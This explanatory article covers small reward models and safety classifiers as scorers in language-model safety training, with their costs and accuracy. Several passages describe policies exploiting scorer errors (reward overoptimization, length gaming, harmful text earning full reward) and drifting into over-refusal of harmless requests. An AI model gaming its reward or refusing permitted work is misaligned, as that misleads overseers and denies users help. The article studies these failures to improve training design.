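# Small reward models and safety classifiers as stand-ins for large scorers in safety training

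## What does a scorer do in safety training?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful text while still answering ordinary questions. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Much of safety training relies on feedback. The model writes a response, a person or a second model rates it, and the training procedure adjusts the first model's parameters so that highly rated responses become more likely. A long training run produces millions of responses, so developers have the second model do most of the rating.

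Any model that does this work is a scorer. The model in training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A large scorer is usually more accurate than a small one but costs more to run, so developers often use the small one as a proxy. Training then pushes the policy towards outputs that the small scorer rates highly, and the developers hope they would have rated those outputs highly too.

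The best-known recipe of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences between responses and fit a scorer to them, and finally optimize the language model against that scorer. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and that holds for a scorer of any size.

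### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings of its own training loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and they give a sense of scale. Each step draws 32 questions. The policy writes 16 responses to each, which makes 512, and every response receives a reward $r_i$. The procedure then compares each response with the others in its group of 16:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

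The result, $A_i$, is the response's advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the policy. The next step starts from the updated policy. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps for R1-Zero, its reasoning-only model, or about 5.3 million rated responses. DeepSeek used fixed rules to rate responses in that run because a program can check a mathematical answer, but no program can check in the same way whether a paragraph is harmful. Older pipelines trained a separate model to estimate the expected reward; recent ones often use group comparisons like DeepSeek's instead, according to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026).

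The reward in safety training can be a single bit. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a run in which a response received a reward of 1 if a safety classifier labelled both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the team had the policy write eight responses to each harmful prompt and removed every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards.

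Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, six harmless and two harmful, and the classifier labels them all correctly. DeepSeek's formula gives each harmless response an advantage of +0.58 and each harmful one −1.73. If the classifier instead labels one of the harmful responses harmless, seven responses get +0.38 each and the other gets −2.65. The mislabeled response is one of the seven, so the update makes it more likely, just as it does the six harmless ones.

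### Kinds of scorer

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that the judge chose and a response $y_r$ that the judge rejected. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of choosing $y_c$ depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training then minimizes the pairwise logistic loss,

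$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the judge's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.70, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

Adding 100 to every score would leave this loss unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero and no threshold above which a response counts as safe. Given two harmful responses, a reward model will still score one higher than the other. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of its language models supplied the preferences by comparing each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomized.

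A guard model, or safety classifier, labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category of harm such as violence or self-harm. Developers can train one on single labelled examples, without pairs. For a classifier that outputs a probability $p$ that the text is unsafe, and a true label $\hat{y}$ of 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe), the standard loss is the binary cross-entropy $-[\hat{y}\log p + (1-\hat{y})\log(1-p)]$. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss as one of several objectives. DeepSeek trained what it calls a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually marked safe or unsafe, so it is in practice a guard model. The Qwen Team's guard models write their labels as text and come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They add a third label, "controversial", for content whose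 harmfulness depends on context, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

A prompted judge is a large general-purpose language model that is given instructions and a response and asked for a verdict. It needs no extra training to act as a judge, and a developer can adapt it to a new safety policy by changing the instructions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for scorers, tried asking judges either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one separately, and kept whichever method worked better for each judge. But a scorer that writes out its judgment takes longer than one that outputs only a number, as Liu and colleagues point out, and this delay recurs with every response.

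A scorer's kind does not determine its size. Guard models tend to be small and prompted judges large, but reward models vary widely in size. DeepSeek, for example, built the reward model for R1 on R1's own architecture.

### Two ways of optimizing against a scorer

The simpler way to use a scorer is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the system keeps the one with the highest rating. No parameters change. The other way is reinforcement learning, the loop above, which rewrites the policy itself. Its objective usually has two parts:

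$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The right-hand one charges the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy at the start of training, at a price $\beta$. The measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

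To calculate the divergence, developers take responses from the new policy, work out how many times more likely each has become than it was under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If every response the new policy writes has become twice as likely, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A divergence of zero means nothing has changed. Developers want a small divergence because a policy close to its starting point probably keeps most of its old abilities.

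The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses were equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 1, the better-rated one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is low, a modest scoring error can therefore determine almost everything about what the policy writes. DeepSeek also replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

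Researchers long used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the divergence of best-of-n, which gives 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample has a two-valued reward, much like a guard model's label. A policy has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ for any $n$, because selection can do no more than remove the output with reward 0. By the same reasoning, when best-of-n selects on any safe/unsafe label and breaks ties at random, the divergence is at most $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses labeled "safe".

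Reinforcement learning has no such stopping point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared RL with best-of-n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that RL used far more KL divergence. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows roughly with $\log n$. Each RL step builds on the one before, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though it gives clean trends within each.

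### Counting a scorer's errors

Papers often report four measures of a guard model's accuracy, all calculated from one table of counts. In an invented example, a guard model classifies 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Guard label "unsafe" | Guard label "safe" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

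Recall is the share of harmful responses that the guard catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 71%. Accuracy is 93.5%, which makes the guard look better than it is, because a guard that labelled every response safe would reach 90%.

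F1 is usually the main figure reported for a scorer, but it doesn't show whether the scorer misses more cases or wrongly flags more. When the Qwen Team tested how well its 4-billion-parameter guard recognizes refusals on one benchmark, F1 was 90.2%, with 98.4% recall and 83.3% precision. The guard missed almost no refusals, but about one in six of the responses it flagged as refusals was not one.

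Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, and they become rarer as training succeeds. If the policy improves until only 10 responses in 1,000 are harmful, and the guard keeps its 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate, it will flag 8 harmful responses and about 50 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 64% to 14%. Late in a successful run, most of the penalties from such a guard therefore apply to harmless text.

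A reward model gives each response a score rather than a label, so its accuracy is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth.

### Filtering text and supplying a reward

Suppose a developer uses the guard in the table to filter a fixed set of 1,000 responses. It deletes 125 and keeps 875, of which 20 are harmful, so the harmful share drops from 10% to 2.3%. That share won't change after filtering, so the developer can decide once whether it is tolerable. Filtering is a common use of guard models, and most published accuracy figures describe this situation.

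The same counts can also describe what a policy writes at the start of training, with the guard's label as the reward. In the mildest case, the policy learns to write only responses the guard labels safe and keeps their original proportions. The harmful share again falls to 2.3%, but the guard misses every harmful response that remains, so its recall on the policy's output falls from 80% to zero. More training against the same guard cannot remove these responses, because they already receive the full reward.

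The reward also does nothing to preserve the proportions. A policy that writes only the 20 missed kinds of response gets a perfect score, and so does one that refuses every request, including harmless ones (over-refusal). Only the KL penalty penalizes either policy.

The pull is stronger with a reward model because its score has no ceiling. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy can keep lengthening its answers past the point where it helps. By then the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If training continues, the reward model's score can keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

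Benchmarks mostly don't measure this, since they test a scorer on text that other models wrote earlier. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues formally that because the reward model rates only the current policy's outputs during RLHF, its accuracy on a fixed benchmark may be misleading when those outputs differ from the benchmark's text. Experimental results so far are consistent with this, though few concern safety. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark closely tracked best-of-n results. For RL, the scores were useful but did not guarantee good results, and performance could drop markedly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

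*R-Align* (2026) reports a starker case. Two judges with similar benchmark accuracy, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy improved under the smaller judge, but under the larger one its average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. A single pair of judges is weak evidence about the effect of size in general, but this case shows that judges with similar benchmark accuracy can produce very different policies.

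DeepSeek ran into this problem with its helpfulness reward model: the reward rose while the policy's performance on programming contests fell. So in the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, so having too few parameters probably didn't cause the problem.

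## How much computation does a smaller scorer save?

A scorer has to process every response the policy writes, so the computation it uses grows with the length of the run. A developer can estimate the number of operations almost directly from the scorer's size, but the savings in time and money are harder to predict because they also depend on how much the scorer writes, how much memory it uses and how long the rest of the training step takes.

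### The cost of one judgment

The parameters of a language model are mostly the entries of large matrices. To process a token, the model multiplies each entry by an input value and adds the product to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass (one run of a text through the model) takes about

$$C \approx 2NT$$

operations for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens. The formula ignores attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. Attention's cost grows with the square of the text's length, but it is a small part of the total at 1,000 tokens.

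The table applies the formula to a 1,000-token text. It assumes two bytes of memory per parameter and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models) that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for recent data-center hardware.

| Scorer's parameters | Operations per judgment | Operations for one million | GPU time for one million | Memory for parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
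| 0.6 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50 minutes | 1.2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 trillion | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 97 hours | 140 GB |

The smallest scorer needs less than 1% as many operations as the largest. An ensemble of five 0.6-billion-parameter scorers would need less than half as many as the 8-billion-parameter scorer.

Whether 97 GPU-hours is a lot depends on how much computation the policy needs. An 8-billion-parameter policy uses about 16 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token response. The KL penalty requires the reference policy's probabilities for the same text, which takes another 16 trillion. The update takes about 48 trillion, with 16 trillion for the forward pass and 32 trillion for the backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. That comes to 80 trillion operations per response before any scoring.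 A 70-billion-parameter scorer raises the total to 220 trillion, an 8-billion one to 96 trillion and a 0.6-billion one to 81 trillion. Going from 70 billion to 8 billion parameters removes 56% of all the operations in the run. Going from 8 billion to 0.6 billion removes only 15% of what is left, because a scorer the size of the policy accounts for only about a sixth of the total.

In practice, scorers often process more text than the response alone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a prompt for the Qwen Team's guard models that also contains the task definition, the safety policy, the list of harm categories and the conversation so far. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) timed a prompted 26-billion-parameter judge that checked medical answers against lists of criteria. It took 0.51 seconds per answer on an Nvidia H100 GPU, or about 14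 GPU-hours for 96,000 answers. At that rate, a million answers would take about 140 GPU-hours, more than the table gives for a 70-billion-parameter scorer. One likely reason is that the judge processed about 5,500 tokens per answer over about four calls.

### Labels and written rationales

A scorer uses the same number of operations to read a token as to write one, but writing is much slower. When the scorer reads a response, the GPU processes all the tokens in parallel, so it fetches each parameter from memory only once. Each token the scorer writes depends on the one before, so the GPU has to fetch every parameter again for each new token.

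The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter scorer, for example, fill 16 GB. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB from memory per second, so one pass over them takes about 5 milliseconds. Reading a 1,000-token response takes 40 milliseconds at the rate assumed in the table. Writing a 210-token rationale requires one pass per token, which takes about a second in total. The rationale therefore adds only 21% to the operations but makes the judgment about 25 times slower. In practice, the scorer judges many responses at once and shares each pass among them, which narrows the gap as long as there is enough memory for large batches.

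In the relatively controlled settings that Liu and colleagues surveyed, reward models that write out a judgment were about five times slower than those that output only a number. The gap was much larger when the model wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens before its verdict.

A rationale of 210 tokens is realistic for a small safety classifier. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models for text and images that reason before they give a label. The 3-billion-parameter version wrote 213 tokens per judgment on average and the 7-billion version 208. An economical variant reduced this to 187 and 180. Training penalizes both variants less for a wrong judgment if the reasoning is longer, which encourages them to reason at more length where they fail. The economical variant's training differs only in that this reduction in the penalty stops growing at a sixth of the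 maximum length. F1 fell from 77.7% to 77.3% for the smaller model and from 78.3% to 77.2% for the larger. So a developer can shorten the reasoning by about an eighth with only a small drop in F1, but a guard that writes 180 tokens is still much slower than one that writes only a label. The Qwen3Guard models write a few short lines giving the label, the harm category and, for responses, whether the response is a refusal.

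A small scorer that writes out its reasoning can therefore be slower than a larger one that doesn't. By the same arithmetic, a 3-billion-parameter guard needs about 0.4 seconds to write 210 tokens for a single response, ten times as long as an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes to read the response and output a number.

The scorers that use the least computation can do without a second model. *PAIR* (2026) describes a reward for training agents (models that carry out tasks over several turns) computed from the policy's own internal activations, which the policy already produces when it processes the text. Two small linear layers turn these activations into a score in about 0.2 milliseconds. Computing 20,000 scores this way takes a few seconds, compared with an estimated 2.8 GPU-hours for a prompted judge. A larger run in the paper's example needs about 770,000 scores, which would take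 the judge over 100 GPU-hours at the same rate.

### Memory and waiting

A scorer also takes up memory while it is loaded, and on a small cluster this may matter more than its speed. Training a policy already requires several times as much memory as its parameters alone, because the training software also stores gradients and running averages for each parameter. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older RL algorithm, uses three more models: the reference policy, the reward model, and a critic that estimates the expected reward.

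In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built an 8-billion-parameter reward model, RAMO, and used it for safety training with PPO. Because GPU memory had to hold both the reward model and the policy, they trained only policies with 1 and 3 billion parameters. A smaller reward model would have left memory for a larger policy, a benefit that a count of operations doesn't include.

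Developers can work around limited GPU memory by moving parameters in and out of it. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a training system in which a prompted judge shares its GPUs with the policy. To leave room for the longest responses, the system keeps at least half of the judge's parameters in the computer's ordinary memory and copies them to the GPU layer by layer. This copying takes considerable time, but the system reduces the delay by copying while the GPU computes.

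A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so $N$ in the formula is the number of active parameters, but the hardware has to store all of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the models the Qwen Team used to label its guard models' training data, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Judging a 1,000-token text with it takes about 44 trillion operations, less than a third of what an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model needs. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 470 GB of memory, more than three times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model.

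Developers can also put the scorer on its own GPUs, but those GPUs may then sit idle. *StageBreaker* (2026), a paper on RL for video models, found that GPUs reserved for scoring were busy for only 36% of each step because they had nothing to do while the policy updated. This arrangement was 22% slower than running everything on shared GPUs. If the scorer is slow, the policy's GPUs wait instead, because the policy can't update until the last response in the batch has a score.

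Poor batching can waste a good part of the computation a small scorer saves. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) tested small reward models on a laptop GPU. The GPU scored 10 responses per second when they padded responses to a common length in batches of eight, and 54 when they grouped responses of similar length. The ratio may differ in a data center, since they used modest hardware and an older type of model, but padding wastes computation on any GPU.

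### Scoring's share of a training step

If scoring takes a fraction $s$ of each step's time and a smaller scorer is $k$ times faster, the smaller scorer shortens the step by a fraction $s(1 - 1/k)$. If scoring takes 5% of the step, even an infinitely fast scorer saves only 5%.

In most published measurements, generation takes up the bulk of the training step, and scoring and the update share the rest. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts generation at more than 68% of RLHF training time. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports between 64% and 82% for an 8-billion-parameter policy on math problems, with the share rising as longer responses were allowed. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for code and 91% for math at a limit of 16,000 tokens, and above 95% at 32,000.

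Fewer works time the scoring separately. When a program checks the answers, scoring takes almost no time. In the first stage of training for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps. In *ARISE* (2026), it took 0.4 of the 51.2 seconds in a baseline step for a 4-billion-parameter policy. For RLHF with a reward model and a 70-billion-parameter policy, the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5 to 8 seconds for scoring in a step of 50 to 75 seconds, or about a tenth. These are ranges for planning rather than timings from one run, but a small share is plausible because the reward model reads each response once, while the policy has to write it.

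A smaller scorer can save substantial time when it replaces a large judge. The settings published in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 32-billion-parameter prompted judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. The judge therefore needs more than four times as many operations per token as the policy. If a judge like this took half the time of each training step, a scorer three times as fast would shorten the step by a third. In image generation, the training method of *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) scores intermediate images as well as finished ones. Scoring took 2.8 seconds per iteration with a lightweight scorer and 114.6 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter one.

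Even occasional use of a larger scorer can add substantially to a run's total computation when the rest of the run needs little. The experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) took about 35 hours each on a single GPU. Rating the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer took another 18 hours, although it scored only a 2,000-item test set every 300 steps.

Responses vary in length, so most GPUs finish generating early and wait for the few longest ones. Zhao and colleagues found that a single unfinished response accounted for between 46% and 82% of generation time. A system that scores responses as they finish can use that waiting time, so a fairly large scorer may add little to the length of the training step. This overlap doesn't reduce electricity or hardware costs, and the scorer needs memory while the policy is still generating responses.

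None of these runs trained a policy on harmful prompts against a guard model, so scoring's share of the step in safety training has to be inferred. Generation probably takes up less of the step there than in math, because the responses are shorter. Wang and colleagues found a median response of 378 tokens in one million real chatbot conversations, whereas more than a tenth of the math responses in Zhao and colleagues' test ran past 8,000. Refusals are often shorter still. Shorter responses also take less computation to score, but the guard's instructions stay the same length. If the guard is no larger than the policy and writes only a label, a reasonable guess is that scoring takes a tenth of the step. Replacing that guard with one a tenth of its size would save less than that. The case for a small guard is much stronger if the alternative is a large judge that writes out its reasoning, because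 scoring could then take up a large part of the step.

Developers who rent a scorer through a company's API pay by the token, regardless of how much of the training step scoring takes up. Plesner and colleagues found that scoring 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a model from Google that anyone can download. Most of this 296-fold difference came from the price per token. Opus used 3.9 times as many tokens, partly because it checked one criterion per call while Gemma checked up to three. Token prices include the provider's margin and are a poor measure of how many operations either model performed.

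## How much accuracy on harmful content is lost as a scorer shrinks?

The fairest comparison is between guard models from one family, which usually have similar training data and the same definition of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* evaluates one such family in three sizes on the same benchmarks. The table gives the average F1 scores in percent.

| Test | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
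| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English responses | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual responses | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

In English, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores about two points lower than the largest, with 8 billion, and uses less than a tenth of the operations per token. It scores ten points lower on RTP-LX, a test of multilingual prompts in 40 languages. The loss on that test varies by language. It is 1.9 points in English, 12.7 in Arabic and an average of 11.7 in the 30 languages that the Qwen Team groups as "others". English and Chinese make up almost half of the training data, so the small model probably had too little training text in the other languages and has too few parameters to make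 up for it.

In safety training a scorer mostly rates responses, and the loss on multilingual responses is only 3.4 points. In Arabic it is 1.4 points in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter model does slightly better than the 8-billion one on multilingual responses. The prompt and response results come from different benchmarks, so they are only loosely comparable, but a developer who looked only at the prompt results would probably overestimate how much accuracy a small guard loses when it supplies the reward.

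These averages overstate the accuracy of all three models. For each benchmark, the Qwen Team used whichever of the strict and loose modes scored higher, and a developer can't make that choice without the correct labels. If the models stay in strict mode, their averages on English prompts fall to 84.7, 85.6 and 86.2. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark therefore adds 3.4 to 3.8 points, more than twice the 1.5-point gap between the smallest and largest models in strict mode. On English responses, the choice adds less than half a point, and the two larger models tie at 83.6 in strict mode.

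Small differences between sizes also depend on which reported score is used. The Qwen Team gives two strict-mode scores for the 4-billion-parameter model on one benchmark of English prompts, 85.6 in one table and 88.4 in another. With the higher score, that model's average on English prompts would be 89.7, which is 0.3 points below the largest model's.

### A test by outside researchers

The Qwen Team was testing its own product. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models from several developers on 5,000 examples in English and Chinese. Each example has a prompt, a final response and a reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. The responses came from two ordinary models and from modified versions of them that rarely refuse, so 45% were unsafe. Three large language models voted on the labels, and people labeled the cases where no model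 in the majority could quote evidence from the text.

The table shows F1, in percent, for the smaller and the larger guard in four families. ShieldGemma comes from Google.

| Family | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 and 8 billion | 85.5 and 88.4 | 71.8 and 75.7 | 81.5 and 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 and 8 billion | 88.2 and 88.3 | 76.6 and 84.3 | 81.7 and 86.1 |
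| PolyGuard | 0.5 and 8 billion | 83.5 and 91.2 | 65.9 and 82.6 | 68.7 and 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 and 9 billion | 49.4 and 60.5 | 53.9 and 59.0 | 50.4 and 57.9 |

Qwen3Guard loses 2.1 points on final responses, close to the 1.9 its developers found in English. Other families lose much more. PolyGuard's small model scores 15 points below its large one on responses, and the gap between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 is about as wide. Qwen3Guard is one well-trained family, so a developer can't assume that another will lose only two points.

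The two YuFeng-XGuard models are nearly equal on prompts, but the smaller is 4.5 points behind on responses and almost 8 on reasoning traces. The gap between PolyGuard's models also doubles from prompts to responses. Published comparisons often cover only prompts, so for these two families they would miss most of the small model's loss on the text a model produces in training. ShieldGemma's gap is larger on prompts, but both its models score so low here that the difference matters little. Most guards did worst on reasoning traces, which matters for a developer who rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers, as the Qwen Team did in its own safety training.

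*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.9% on seven sets of prompts for its 0.8-billion-parameter guard and 92.1% for its 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's precision is 0.5 points lower (91.8% against 92.3%) and its recall is 1.7 points lower (90.5% against 92.2%). Its extra errors are therefore mostly harmful prompts that it misses, about 9.5% of them compared with 7.8% for the larger model. If the same holds for responses, a policy trained against the smaller model would find somewhat more harmful text that earns the full reward, while the number of harmless responses that lose their reward would hardly change.

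### Larger guards with lower scores

Size is a poor guide to accuracy across model families. In the Qwen Team's tests, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averages 70.0% on English prompts, 18 points behind the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has about a forty-fifth as many parameters. Without the benefit of choosing between modes, the smaller model would still lead by almost 15 points. Within the ShieldGemma family, the 9-billion-parameter version averages 70.4% on English prompts, although the 27-billion version scores 3 to 6 points higher on the other five tests.

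Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and is newer than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, but it scores lower on all six of the Qwen Team's tests. The gap is 3.5 points on English prompts, 3.2 on English responses and 12.4 on multilingual responses. Wu and colleagues also found that it scored lower, by 7 points on prompts, 3 on responses and 12 on reasoning traces. The two models have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a developer who picks the largest guard in a series can get a less accurate one.

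Some very small guards score close to much larger ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters. In a comparison with much larger guards, it came within 1.7 points of the best average on harmful prompts and had the second-highest average on harmful responses. In Wu and colleagues' test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion parameters scored 81.4% on final responses, about the same as Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion.

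*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 were more accurate than the larger ones. This result deserves caution, and it is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found.

In Young's runs, the three Llama Guard models caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts. Wu and colleagues measured an F1 of 73% on prompts for the larger Llama Guard 3, which is possible only if it caught at least 58% of the harmful ones. The two studies must have used very different prompts or run the guards very differently.

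### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

A guard's benchmark score depends on both how well it recognizes the content it was built to flag and how closely its definition of harm matches the benchmark's. For example, Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, hosted by NVIDIA, compares it with Llama Guard 3 on an in-house test of model outputs. Llama Guard 4 scores 8 F1 points higher in English, with higher recall and fewer false positives, and the two models are level in other languages. Meta presumably labeled that test by its own definition of harm, and Llama Guard 3 scores higher on tests that follow other definitions.

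A classifier's score can depend heavily on how it defines harmful content. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes use the same parameters and differ only in how they treat controversial content. On Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode, while the smallest and largest models differ by only 0.6 points in strict mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is more permissive, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports a wider gap between modes for the smallest Qwen3Guard on a Chinese benchmark, where its average F1 in one of several groups of harm categories was 76.4% in strict mode and 49.1% in loose mode.

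A guard's strictness depends partly on the mix of examples in its training data. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the resulting model labeled some borderline cases safe instead of unsafe. Two guards from different developers can therefore disagree about the same text even if both have learned their training labels perfectly, and ranking them by F1 will make this look like a difference in accuracy.

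The Qwen Team found that definitions of harm diverge more for prompts than for responses. The team suggests that some benchmarks don't flag a borderline prompt because the model may still answer it safely, while others do. This is consistent with the choice of mode having little effect on English responses, and it is a reason to give response benchmarks more weight when choosing a scorer for training.

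People disagree about hard cases too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, choosing prompts that an ensemble of classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of harm. The new labels matched the original ones for 72% of the prompts, so a guard that reproduced the new labels exactly would be only 72% accurate by the old ones. Where several annotators labeled the same prompt, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On borderline content, a larger model's extra accuracy may come partly from learning the habits of one group of annotators.

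Familiar benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy of a guard that has seen similar text in training. Young wrote 145 new prompts and found that Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters classified 33.8% of them correctly, compared with 91.0% of prompts from public sources. Young suspects that benchmark text had leaked into the training data. The new prompts may also have followed a different definition of harm, since many were borderline by design. The exact figure is unreliable because the sample is small and one author designed it, but the 57-point drop is far larger than any difference the Qwen Team found between Qwen3Guard's three sizes.

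A small guard with the right definition of harm can be a better proxy than a large one with the wrong definition. To find out which guard is better, a developer can label a few hundred of the policy's own responses by the definition they want and test both guards on them.

### False alarms once harm is rare

Benchmarks usually contain about as much harmful text as harmless text, whereas a policy in safety training writes less and less of it. For a scorer with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, when a share $q$ of the responses is harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

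$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rq}{Rq + F(1-q)}$$

This is why precision fell from 64% to 14% for the guard in the earlier example, which had 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. To keep precision at 64% when only 1% of responses are harmful, the guard would need a false-positive rate of about 0.45%.

Suppose training compares responses in groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, and the scorer's errors are independent. A group changes the policy only if its rewards differ, so with a safe/unsafe label at least one response has to be flagged. When 10% of responses are harmful, 88% of groups contain a flag, and in about a sixth of those every flag is false. When 1% are harmful, 61% of groups still contain a flag, but in 80% of those every flag is false, so most updates push the policy away from harmless text. Real errors cluster on particular prompts, so these figures are rough.

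A harmless response still gets an average reward of 0.95 and a harmful one 0.20, whatever the mix of the two, so the training signal remains. If the false flags fall at random, they largely cancel out over many updates and mainly slow training down. They do more damage if the guard keeps flagging the same kind of harmless text, such as medical questions about overdoses, because the policy then learns to avoid it, which is one route to over-refusal.

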